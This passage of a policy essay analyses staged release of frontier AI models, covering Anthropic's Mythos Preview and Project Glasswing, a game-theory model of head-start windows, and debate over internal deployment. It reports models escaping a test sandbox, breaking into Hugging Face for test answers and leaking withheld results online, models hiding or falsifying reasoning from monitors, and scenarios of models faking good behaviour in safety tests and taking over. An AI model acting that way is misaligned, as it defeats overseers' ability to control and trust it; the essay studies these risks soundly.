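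Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's skill at turning flaws into working attacks, or exploits. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. In a rerun of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to write an exploit overnight and had a finished one in the morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, name this skill as one of the main reasons for avoiding a general release. Anthropic had not trained the model for it. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so the company could not easily have sold a model with those improvements but without the skill.

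Outsiders could check little of this in April because over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, and Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports so it could later prove that it had them at the time. Expert contractors reviewed 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

The British government's AI Security Institute supplied more independent evidence in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time. It was the first to finish the 32-step simulated attack that the institute later used to test GLM-5.2, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended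 systems but left open whether it could break into well-defended ones.

### Who got the model, and on what terms

Carlini and colleagues expect powerful AI models to favour defenders eventually, as fuzzers have. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared when the tools appeared, but defenders now run them on a huge scale and software is safer for it. Until AI models reach that point, attackers could gain the advantage if developers release them carelessly, so Anthropic wanted defenders to start using the models first.

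According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written commitments on dangerous models. Anthropic judged the likely consequences of one release, and it could have decided the other way without breaking that policy.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access to the model, Mythos Preview. Partners could use it only for defence. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days. It did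 not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to release models of the same class once it had filters that could block their most dangerous outputs.

At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Anthropic told reporters that the partners had wanted this because they feared exposing sensitive findings and attracting attackers, according to Quartz (2026). In May, under pressure from lawmakers, Anthropic let them share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they followed the usual precautions. The change affects how much good a pre-release can do, because a small bank outside the programme benefits from a partner's discovery only if somebody warns it or gives it repaired software.

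On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 further partners in more than 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and health care. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. In the announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Its roughly 200 partners were at most one in a thousand of them. That fraction understates the protection, because a repair to a popular operating system also helps people outside the programme. Whether a private company should choose who goes first is a separate question. In October Anthropic opened three tiers of access for security professionals and moved Glasswing's members into one of them.

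### Finding flaws and repairing them

Mozilla's work on Firefox is the best-documented success. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found by an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla's engineers rate 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. High severity means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw.

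A single flaw, even a high-severity one, seldom lets an attacker take over Firefox. The browser runs each website in a restricted compartment, and attackers usually have to combine several flaws to get out of it. Mozilla generally spends its time repairing flaws rather than building exploits to find out which ones criminals could use, so nobody knows how many attacks the 271 repairs prevented.

The rise from 22 to 271 also overstates what Mythos Preview contributed. Between the two searches, Mozilla had built a system that ran many searches in parallel, tested each suspected flaw automatically and discarded duplicates. Mozilla credits both this system and the better model. It had already found many unknown flaws by using the system with Opus 4.6, so it would probably have found some of the 271 without early access. To separate the two effects, Mozilla would have to run both models in the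 finished system on the same code.

The repairs took a lot of work. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code. Few open-source projects have that many people. Anthropic reported in the May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. It had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). Several maintainers told Anthropic they lacked capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

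The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found these figures fishy and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic answered the point about patches in its own update, saying that most of the reports were still within the 90 days it allowed for repairs and that maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it. But it conceded that its reports were adding to the workload of people who were already overworked.

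Many defenders, then, were short of engineers' time. Companies used Claude Security, a tool that ran on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were this fast largely because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. For an overloaded maintainer, a better tool for finding flaws mostly adds to the backlog. Early access helps more when the model can also write and test patches, and by June many of Glasswing's partners were using Mythos Preview to write them.

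### Keeping the head start

Two weeks after the April announcement, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems and had detected no breach of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Bloomberg also reported, according to Fortune (2026), that the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks.

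If this is accurate, some outsiders had the model as early as the official partners did. The group seems to have done no harm, but a hostile intelligence service would not have told a journalist about its access. Because Anthropic hosts the model, it could at least cut off an intruder once it found one.

Giving more defenders access to a model also gives outsiders more ways to reach it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each organisation has a 0.1% chance every week of letting an outsider use the model, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, the chance that no outsider gains access in 24 weeks is 0.999^(50 × 24), or about 30%. With 200 organisations, it is under 1%. The larger programme may still be better, because 200 organisations can repair more software than 50, and one intruder does less damage than general availability would. But the developer should expect some attackers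 to get the model early. A shorter list of partners would not have prevented the access that Bloomberg reported, because the vendor was working for Anthropic.

### The precedent of vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers have long dealt with a smaller version of this problem. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and publishes the details after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) attributes the standard justification for this practice to a model that Arora, Telang and Xu published in 2008. Publishing at once would leave users unprotected, while keeping quiet indefinitely would let the software maker put off the repair, so the best deadline lies somewhere in between.

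The practice works when attackers don't already know about the flaw, the maker can patch it before they discover it, and users install the patch before attackers can use it to work out an exploit. AI has weakened all three conditions. GLM-5.3 built attacks from Firefox's public fixes, so the last condition did not hold there. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the decision about timing has moved from the people who find flaws to the laboratories that decide who gets the models.

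The comparison with disclosure supports giving defenders a limited head start, but it doesn't help much in deciding how long that should last. A flaw usually has a definite fix, but a model can keep finding unlisted flaws, so defenders never finish. Keeping one flaw secret also does the public very little harm, while withholding a general-purpose model disadvantages every honest user, most of whom have nothing to do with security. The 90-day deadline also puts pressure on the software maker, whereas Glasswing's partners faced no fixed date, only the prospect of rival models. In June, Anthropic predicted that many companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months.

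### The release as a race

Landolt and colleagues try to calculate the right length for the head start. Their game lasts 48 rounds of one week each. The laboratory moves first and announces a window *W*, the number of rounds for which it will keep the new model from attackers. It has three kinds of policy:

- Public release (*W* = 0) gives both sides the new model immediately.
- Pre-release (*W* from 1 to 48) gives it to the defender immediately and to the attacker after *W* rounds, when it becomes public.
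- Embargo leaves both sides with the previous model for the whole game.

The defender and the attacker then race over one or more flaws. The attacker must discover a flaw and build an exploit or, once a patch is out, derive an exploit from the patch. The defender must discover the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Each side can attempt one step per round. A step's chance of success depends on which AI model that side has, except that shipping a tested patch always works.

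Each round that the attacker uses a finished exploit, the defender loses 1 unit multiplied by the share of machines without the patch. The share with the patch starts at zero when the defender releases it and grows by about 11 percentage points a round. Every machine has the patch after nine rounds, or 63 days, the average time the software industry takes to fix a known flaw.

Working backwards from the last round, Landolt and colleagues find the best play for both sides under each policy. The laboratory then chooses the policy with the highest payoff,

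*U* = *u* − *cℓ*.

Here *u* is the defender's welfare, which is the negative of the expected damage minus a small penalty for each action the defender takes. The loss from each round of delay is *c*, and *ℓ* is the number of rounds the attacker goes without the model, which is 0 for a public release, *W* for a pre-release and 48 for an embargo. *c* corresponds to the good that people lose each month in the earlier calculation about delay. The rise in *u* combines the harm people avoid during the delay with the lasting gain from preparation.

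The main idea can be understood without game theory, by comparing how long an attacker and a defender take on average. A step that succeeds with probability *p* in each round takes an average of 1/*p* rounds. Landolt and colleagues give anyone using Mythos Preview a 0.31 chance per round of discovering a flaw and a 0.26 chance of turning it into an exploit, so an attacker needs an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 rounds. A defender has the same chance of discovering the flaw, a 0.31 chance per round of writing a patch and a 0.37 chance of testing it, then needs one round to ship it. This takes an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 rounds. The same calculation gives the average times for the other AI models they consider.

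| AI model in use | Rounds until the attacker has an exploit | Rounds until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, both sides | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini, both sides | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, both sides | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, both sides | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Mythos Preview, both sides | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Opus 4.6 for the attacker, Mythos Preview for the defender | 11.7 | 10.2 |

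If both sides get Mythos Preview, the attacker has a working exploit about three weeks before the patch exists. If only the defender gets it and the attacker uses Opus 4.6, the patch comes out a week and a half before the exploit. The improvement is modest because users take nine weeks to install the patch, so on these averages only about 17% of machines have it when the exploit is ready.

Landolt and colleagues state as a general rule that the attacker finishes first, because the defender has more steps to complete. Their own rates contradict this for the two oldest models. With GPT-4o, the defender ships a patch in 34.7 rounds, before the attacker finishes in 39.3, because the model has only a 4% chance per round of building an exploit. The difficulty of the steps matters more than their number, and the attacker moved ahead only as AI models became better at writing exploits. A head start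 still helps the defender with GPT-4o, since many machines remain exposed when an exploit arrives five weeks after the patch.

### A window of 24 weeks

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws and a delay cost of 0.05 per round, the best policy is a pre-release of 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Compared with a public release, it raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 and lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. The welfare gain is roughly equal to the damage an attacker would do by exploiting one completely unpatched flaw for three and a half weeks. After subtracting the total delay cost of 24 × 0.05 = 1.2, the laboratory's payoff rises by 2.28.

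Waiting much longer than 24 rounds would achieve little. When Landolt and colleagues hold the attacker at the level of Opus 4.6, welfare is 3.75 higher than under public release, and a 24-round window already secures most of that gain.

They also varied the success rates at random in a simpler, one-flaw version of the game, 150 times for each of four steps between successive AI models. Pre-release was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the draws, and it did best for the step to Mythos Preview. For that step, the median window was 12 rounds, and the middle 80% of results lay between 9 and 15.

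Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and opened Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days later. That allows nine rounds, which is well short of 24 but just inside the range for a single flaw. The comparison is rough because some partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was longer than 63 days. And if Fable 5's filters worked, attackers still lacked the new abilities after 9 June, and defenders kept their head start.

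### How far to trust the result

The direction of the result deserves more confidence than the number of weeks, because nobody has measured the success rates it depends on. Landolt and colleagues gave benchmark results and other evidence to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, and had it estimate the rates while playing five security experts. The random draws reflect only the disagreement among these five characters. Because one model played all of them, they could easily share a mistake, and their agreement would then be little evidence that the estimates are right.

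The rates also fit poorly with reports from practice. In the game, an attacker with Mythos Preview needs almost four weeks on average to turn a known flaw into an exploit, but Anthropic's engineers got some exploits overnight. A defender in the game needs nearly seven weeks to write, test and ship a patch, while Anthropic reports an average of two weeks for serious flaws. These reports leave out or undercount failed attempts and unfinished patches, so they make both sides look faster than they are. Even so, the gap is large enough that a developer should not plan around 168 days. Landolt and colleagues claim to have identified a good strategy, but not a precise duration.

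The cost of delay is also an assumption. They had no public data for it, so they tried a range of values on an artificial example, found that an intermediate window was best only within part of that range, and picked a value from that part. For Mythos Preview, some pre-release was the best policy at every cost they examined, but the best length depended on the cost. If each round of delay cost 0.145 instead of 0.05, a 24-round window would be no better than immediate release, though a shorter one might still be better. The percentages from the random draws don't reflect this uncertainty, because only the success rates varied between draws.

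The figure of 0.05 may be too low, since under the same assumptions OpenAI should have kept o4-mini, an ordinary commercial model of 2025, from the public for a median of 25 weeks. The game counts uses of an AI model other than attacking and defending software only through *c*, which covers the laboratory's own losses. A consequentialist would replace *c* with everyone's losses, including those of students and doctors who would have used the model for other things, and these could be far larger than the company's lost sales. The replacement could also lower *c*, since a company that fears losing customers to a rival may count a week's delay as a greater loss than society does. Landolt and colleagues warn that a laboratory may therefore choose too short a window.

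The game does not include rival developers. In reality, a window closes when any developer gives attackers an equivalent model. According to Epoch AI's review of the evidence, sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch led to no catastrophe. If they are right, either releasing Mythos Preview was less dangerous than Anthropic feared or OpenAI's model was harder to misuse than its scores suggest. A 168-day window that opened on 7 April would have lasted until 22 September. GLM-5.3 came out about five months into it, so the last weeks would probably have protected very little.

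The game also has a single defender, who gets the model at once, but Glasswing admitted about 200 organisations and left everyone else with older models. Suppose that its partners look after a share *s* of the software that attackers could exploit, and that the rest gains nothing from the window. The welfare gain then falls to about 3.48*s*, while the loss from delay is still 1.2, so the 24-week window beats immediate release only if *s* is above roughly a third. Partners that make operating systems, browsers and cloud services could plausibly reach that share, but a few banks probably could not. Admitting more organisations can therefore do more good than extending the window for existing partners, at least until leaks become a serious problem.

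Some of the game's simplifications understate the harm from attacks, and others overstate it. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can, so the game understates the harm. The attacker cares only about doing damage and loses nothing by making an attempt, which overstates the harm from criminals who want a profit. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

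The case for giving defenders early access to a tool like Mythos Preview holds despite these objections. It requires only that defenders can make repairs with the tool, that the repairs reach users, and that most attackers don't have anything as good in the meantime. The Firefox results strongly support the first condition, though the slow repair of open-source software shows that it does not hold everywhere.

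### Biology

The argument may not carry over to biological weapons, because defenders cannot release a patch against them. According to the system card, Anthropic instead put filters on Mythos Preview during Glasswing to block dangerous biological and chemical requests, and allowed exemptions only through access controls. It also judged that the risk of a catastrophe from new kinds of biological or chemical weapons would stay low even if it released the model generally. Biological risk was not its reason for starting Glasswing, and the programme provides no evidence about how early access would work against that risk.

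The nearest thing to a patch is a vaccine or drug. Developers have to test it on people, manufacture it and distribute it, and an AI model can speed up only some of this work. Suppose the game is unchanged except that testing takes a year on average, whichever AI model the defender has. The defender with Mythos Preview now needs about 59 rounds to ship a vaccine or drug, longer than the game lasts. The attacker needs 7 rounds with Mythos Preview or 12 with Opus 4.6. Keeping the new model from the attacker still delays the attack a little, but an embargo would delay it just as much, because early access no longer gives the defender any protection before the attack.

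A vaccine also protects against only one pathogen or a few related ones, so defenders would have to guess which one an attacker will choose. Some other defences work against many pathogens. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' orders, and governments can monitor sewage for new diseases or stockpile masks. Early access to an AI model could be valuable if the model greatly improved the screening, but it does not remove the main obstacles to stockpiling masks, which are money and factories.

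A developer proposing a pre-release in biology would therefore need to name a specific defence it expects people to build during the early-access period, and show that they could not build it as quickly with an existing model. If it can't, it has to rely on filters or withhold the dangerous ability. Exempting vetted researchers from the filters can still be worthwhile, because it lets people who study diseases and vaccines keep benefits they would otherwise lose.

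## What is lost when a model stays inside the company

The calculations so far have assumed that withholding a model keeps its dangers from the world for some months, which applies only if nobody runs the model. In practice, a company that withholds a model usually keeps using it, often to write code and run experiments for the next one, while the public uses a weaker model. The internal–public gap is the difference in capability between a company's best model and the best one the public can use. Some people who worry a lot about AI now think that widening this gap does more harm than most releases would.

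### Harm from models the public never had

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) observed that companies' safety policies concentrated on testing before public release, much as carmakers crash-test cars before selling them. That makes sense when the main danger is to the customer, but an AI model can be dangerous while it is still inside the company, where it may already be running on thousands of processors with access to the company's code. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

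Two incidents at OpenAI in July 2026 showed that models kept inside a company can still harm people outside it. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable unreleased model escaped from an isolated test environment. They broke into Hugging Face's database, which held answers to the test they were taking. The day before it reported this, OpenAI had disclosed that it had pulled back an unreleased model. That model had been told to keep its benchmark results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such accidents to a new aircraft crashing during a test flight and hitting people who were never passengers.

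Companies may also guard their internal models less carefully than their products. Research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with senior OpenAI and Anthropic researchers, told Gioino that companies have often not applied safeguards to the models they use themselves (*We can't trust them completely*, 2026).

Releasing these models would not have prevented either incident at OpenAI. The incidents are a reason to control internal use, but they don't by themselves show that withholding a model from the public makes things worse.

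### The argument against delaying release alone

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues against holding back powerful models. It appeared on AI Futures Notes, the blog of the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes automated within a few years. The author presents the views as personal. The essay dates from about the last week of June 2026, since it describes Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos, on 24 February, as "4 months ago". It is mainly about two disasters: an AI system taking power for goals that no human has, and an AI system taking power on behalf of a few people. The argument has five premises.

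1. A company lets a new model do AI research before the public can use it, and the model helps to build a more capable successor.
2. The successor's goals depend on the model that did the research. If that model was misaligned, meaning that it had goals its developers did not intend, the successor probably will be too.
3. Once a successor could take over, people will probably fail to keep it from being widely used. It might pass safety tests by faking good behaviour, outmanoeuvre its opponents or escape, and its usefulness would put the company under heavy pressure to release it.
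4. The best time to intervene is therefore before the earlier model takes over the research.
5. Delaying public release has costs in the meantime. The public and governments understand less of what is coming, a few companies hold more of the power, and outside safety researchers have weaker models to study and to work with.

The author tentatively concludes that nobody should delay public release without also slowing development and internal use.

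The first premise increasingly describes normal practice. Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote over 80% of its code. The second premise is less secure, because it concerns a model that automates the research completely. While people still choose the experiments and check the results, they have some chance of noticing a model that is steering its successor, though a capable one could falsify numbers or hide inconvenient results.

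If the first four premises are all true, they show that delaying release offers little protection against a takeover, but only the fifth can show that delay is harmful. Suppose a company will start using a model for research on 1 March whether or not it also releases the model to the public. The research is then equally dangerous in both cases, so that danger, like the harm from a rival's release, gives no reason to prefer either choice.

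The formula for the value of a delay has room for this harm. Withholding for *L* months was worth *L*(*h* − *b*) + *R*, where *h* and *b* are the monthly harm and good of a release and *R* is the lasting gain from preparation. Let *g* be the monthly harm from leaving the public less informed and less powerful. Withholding is then worth

*L*(*h* − *b* − *g*) + *R*.

In one of the earlier invented cases, *h* was 6, *b* was 8, *L* was 4 and *R* was 12, which favoured withholding by 4 units. If *g* is 1, that advantage disappears, and if *g* is 2, release is better by 4. Nobody has measured *g*, and people who expect AI to automate its own research soon will estimate it to be far higher than people who don't.

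### What the argument concedes

AI Futures Notes concedes much of the case for withholding models to prevent human misuse. The author thinks that delaying release helps in the near term, has unclear effects over roughly the next one to five years, and probably does harm after that. By then the worst weapons may come from technologies that future AI systems invent, and safety would depend on how well society had handled AI in general. The author also allows that, for some years, the best defence against misuse might be to keep the public's AI far behind the most capable models, giving defenders the largest possible advantage. That would have serious drawbacks, and a single lapse would expose an unprepared public to a sudden jump in capability.

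The author thinks faster research by rivals is plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing a model. Competitors can distil the model or use it to automate their own work, which brings dangerous systems closer and shortens the leader's head start. The author guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this drawback but gives no estimate, and much of the conclusion depends on that guess. If a release sped up several rivals but left the public only slightly better informed, someone could accept all five premises and still favour withholding the model.

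The author also admits that delaying public release might be a useful step towards delaying internal use, and asks people who support it for that reason to say so. The author is more concerned about laws that apply only at release. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk before they release a frontier model, so a company can put off publishing one by keeping the model internal.

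The author tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. But a consequentialist also has to count smaller harms, including the attacks that Project Glasswing gave defenders time to prevent. The general recommendation still holds despite this objection, because Anthropic could have run Glasswing while keeping Mythos out of its own capability research until the public had a comparable model.

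The essay describes Mythos as still unreleased in late June, which is accurate for the unfiltered model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, the filtered counterpart of Mythos, on 9 June, but by late June the US government had placed export controls on it. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an October post that the company had held Mythos back from February to June, which fits the launch of Fable 5. He thought the delay had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months.

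### How wide the gap is

The best evidence about the gap comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its staff had benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, data on training and about 15 interviews. In its report of 5 November, which thezvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the present speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though with significant uncertainty.

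The public could not have seen all of this from the released models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2 (which finished training in July), Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October). Anthropic's technical report on a released model, Haiku 5.5, had put the speed-up at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The confidence interval easily covers both numbers, so the unreleased models strengthened the evidence for a speed-up without changing its estimated size much.

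METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic probably uses a larger set of internal benchmarks, so points on the two indexes are not equivalent. METR also warns that AECI covers tasks whose answers are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton uses a METR chart of public and internal models to calculate the average gap between them. He compares the best internal score with the best public score on each day from late February, when an early version of Mythos Preview came into internal use, to late September, when Model 4 did. The average gap is about 5 points, or 5.4 if he allows for a period when Fable was rolled back.

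This average can hide large swings. Suppose the company leads the public by 8 points for 100 days and then releases a model that cuts the lead to 2 points for the next 100. The average is (100 × 8 + 100 × 2) / 200 = 5, although the gap was not 5 on any day. Brinton's period also starts when an unusually strong model entered internal use, which may make the average higher than it would be over a longer period. On the other hand, the average may be too low because METR dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, which leaves out any earlier use by a smaller group.

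The time that a 5-point gap represents depends on the speed of progress. If the index rose by 15 points a year, the gap would equal four months of progress, and at 30 points a year only two. A company that always released its models four months late would therefore leave the public further behind as its progress sped up, with the gap growing from 5 to 10 points if the speed doubled.

### The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI

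On 24 November Mills reported for Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described the unreleased models as difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some sources said the most advanced models hid their reasoning or produced a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

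Employees and outside researchers were discussing several responses. The companies could stop releasing frontier models to the public and use future ones only internally. They could also keep the models internal but sell products for business, science and mathematics that use some of their abilities. Some people wanted the companies to stop training new models.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson went further and told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. With that reply, Anthropic accepted the central claim of the AI Futures essay, at least in principle.

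Mills had unusually many sources for a report of this kind, but she gives no figures for how many employees hold the view she attributes to "many", how much stronger the unreleased models are, or how often they evaded control. Her report is good evidence that the debate was taking place, but it does little to show which side was right.

### Making a new model wait

Six days later Amodei published the second part of an essay calling for slower AI development. He thought present AI was not yet capable of full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement, but that it might be soon. He proposed a waiting period to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compared this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

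The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel liked the idea but thought it left out the public. In his 2 December essay, *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), he proposed an amendment that would require the model to be in public use throughout the waiting period. Brinton had suggested a simpler rule a week earlier.

| Rule | When a new model may help build its successor | Must the public have it first? |
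|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's present practice | 14 days after training, with safety work exempt | No |
| Amodei's proposed law | After 60 to 90 days, or longer if a qualified agency extends the period | No |
| Patel's amendment | After at least 90 days of public use | Yes |
| Brinton's rule | Once the company has released it | Yes |

METR's dates show how much the length of the wait matters. Model 2 finished training in July and Model 4 in September or October. A 14-day wait would barely have interrupted that sequence. With a 90-day wait, Model 2 could not have contributed to Model 3 and could have contributed to Model 4 only at the very end, if at all. Patel's 90 days would begin even later, after the company had built the filters and monitoring for a public service.

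Anthropic's own rule also depends on trust. Tech Trenches points out that the company decides which work counts as safety research and which as making models more capable, and that outsiders can't see either kind of work. Amodei announced at the same time that training for Anthropic's next model would start in January instead of November. Outsiders had no independent way to check this delay either. A listing document that Anthropic filed in October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches takes this as some evidence that the delay is real, because false statements in such documents carry legal risk.

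Amodei also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until Anthropic was better at detecting misuse. The delay to training is the kind of slowdown AI Futures Notes called for alongside delayed releases. But Anthropic could still use a finished model for research after 14 days while the public waited indefinitely, an arrangement that Patel's amendment would prohibit.

### Is a model that is unsafe for the public unsafe for research?

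Patel would give companies time before releasing a model to make it honest and to build filters against weapons and cyberattacks, but he would not let them use it to build a successor until they had done so. He compares a company that uses it sooner to someone who thinks his dog is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby.

His main reason is that the problems a company must solve before a public release are among those it must solve before automating its research. If its monitors can't catch a model helping a stranger make a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch a group of AI agents corrupting the next model's training data.

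The claim is too strong. A model with no goals of its own might help anyone who asks, including someone who wants a virus. Releasing it without reliable filters would be reckless, but a company could let 200 vetted researchers use it and keep a record of everything they did. A company can also monitor its own research much more closely than it can monitor millions of customers. Patel's comparison works well when the danger comes from what the model itself might do, but much less well when it comes from the model's users, as it did in much of the concern about Mythos Preview.

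A public record of safe use is also limited evidence that a model is safe for research, because few customers ask a chatbot to design a new AI model. Patel suggests that public models might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors can't use them to catch up during the waiting period. The 90 days of public use would then not test the model on the research it was about to be given. The refusals would not stop distillation either, since a competitor can train on answers to ordinary questions.

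The rule could also make a company less careful about release. At present a firm that doubts its filters can withhold the model and lose only sales. Under Patel's or Brinton's rule it would also lose its best research tool, so it would have a strong reason to decide that the filters are good enough. A regulator who judged the filters independently would reduce this problem. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objects to relying on a regulator. Freedom Bunker quotes his complaint that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI and none about aligning the officials who would control it.

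Some models may be too dangerous either to release or to use internally. AI Futures Notes acknowledges in a footnote that such a model might be too dangerous even to train, since it could escape or persuade people to use it. Both rules would then leave the company with a model it could neither sell nor use for research. Consequentialists should welcome this option, because anyone who compares only public release with internal use may pick the less harmful of the two when switching the model off would be better than either.

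Patel expects companies to prefer internal use unless someone stops them. Preparing a release takes filters, legal work, arrangements with cloud companies and extra training for tasks such as making slides, none of which helps to build the next model. Releases that threaten people's jobs may also provoke governments, and a company that expects to reach superintelligence first may care little about sales. If he is right about the effort involved, withholding a model frees staff and computing power for automated research. Internal use would then be more dangerous when the model is withheld than when it is released, and the case against withholding would be stronger than it is in the AI Futures essay.

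### What outsiders could find

Public use exposes a model to more people and stranger requests than any test team could. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* describes a scenario from David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left the company, in which a model recognises a safety test, behaves well in it and acts differently in real use. Public use may reveal such behaviour, because ordinary customers are harder to mistake for testers.

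But the worst faults known from 2026 were found without the public's help. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its own tests had found. Measuring how much public use adds would require a count of the serious faults that customers find in a model after its developer has finished testing, and AI Futures Notes does not give one. It seems very likely that the public would find some additional faults, but much less certain that these would include the ones that matter for automated research.

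Outside experts with access to the company can look for those directly. The first part of Amodei's essay, published in September, proposed embedded evaluators, who would work inside each company with access like an employee's. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would examine finished models and also training processes, which customers cannot examine. But the arrangement depends on the companies' cooperation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wrote on 3 December that the companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

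Such access let METR see internal scores at Anthropic that revealed a faster pace than the public models did. But Anthropic had the right to redact METR's full report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have shown other developers how to go faster. He may well be right, but without the evidence the public has to take METR's word for the conclusion.

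According to Marcus's *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed that a standards body review frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The review could catch faults before customers encounter them. But if the company can use the model for research in the meantime, the review may add up to a month to the gap. Hassabis's proposal would work better with a waiting period like Amodei's, so that internal and public use both wait for the same tests.

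AI Futures Notes guesses that giving a model only to selected partners forgoes most of the benefits of a public release. That seems right for public awareness, because people learn a lot about what AI can do by using it, and reports from a few experts are a poor replacement. But a small team with access to the company's records should be better than a million customers at finding sabotage in a training process. People who mainly fear a hidden fault in automated research therefore have good reason to press for giving evaluators access first, while those more worried about an uninformed public or a concentration of power have more reason to support Patel.

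### The benefits people go without

When a company withholds a model, people also go without whatever it would have done for them. This loss doesn't depend on any theory about AI takeover.

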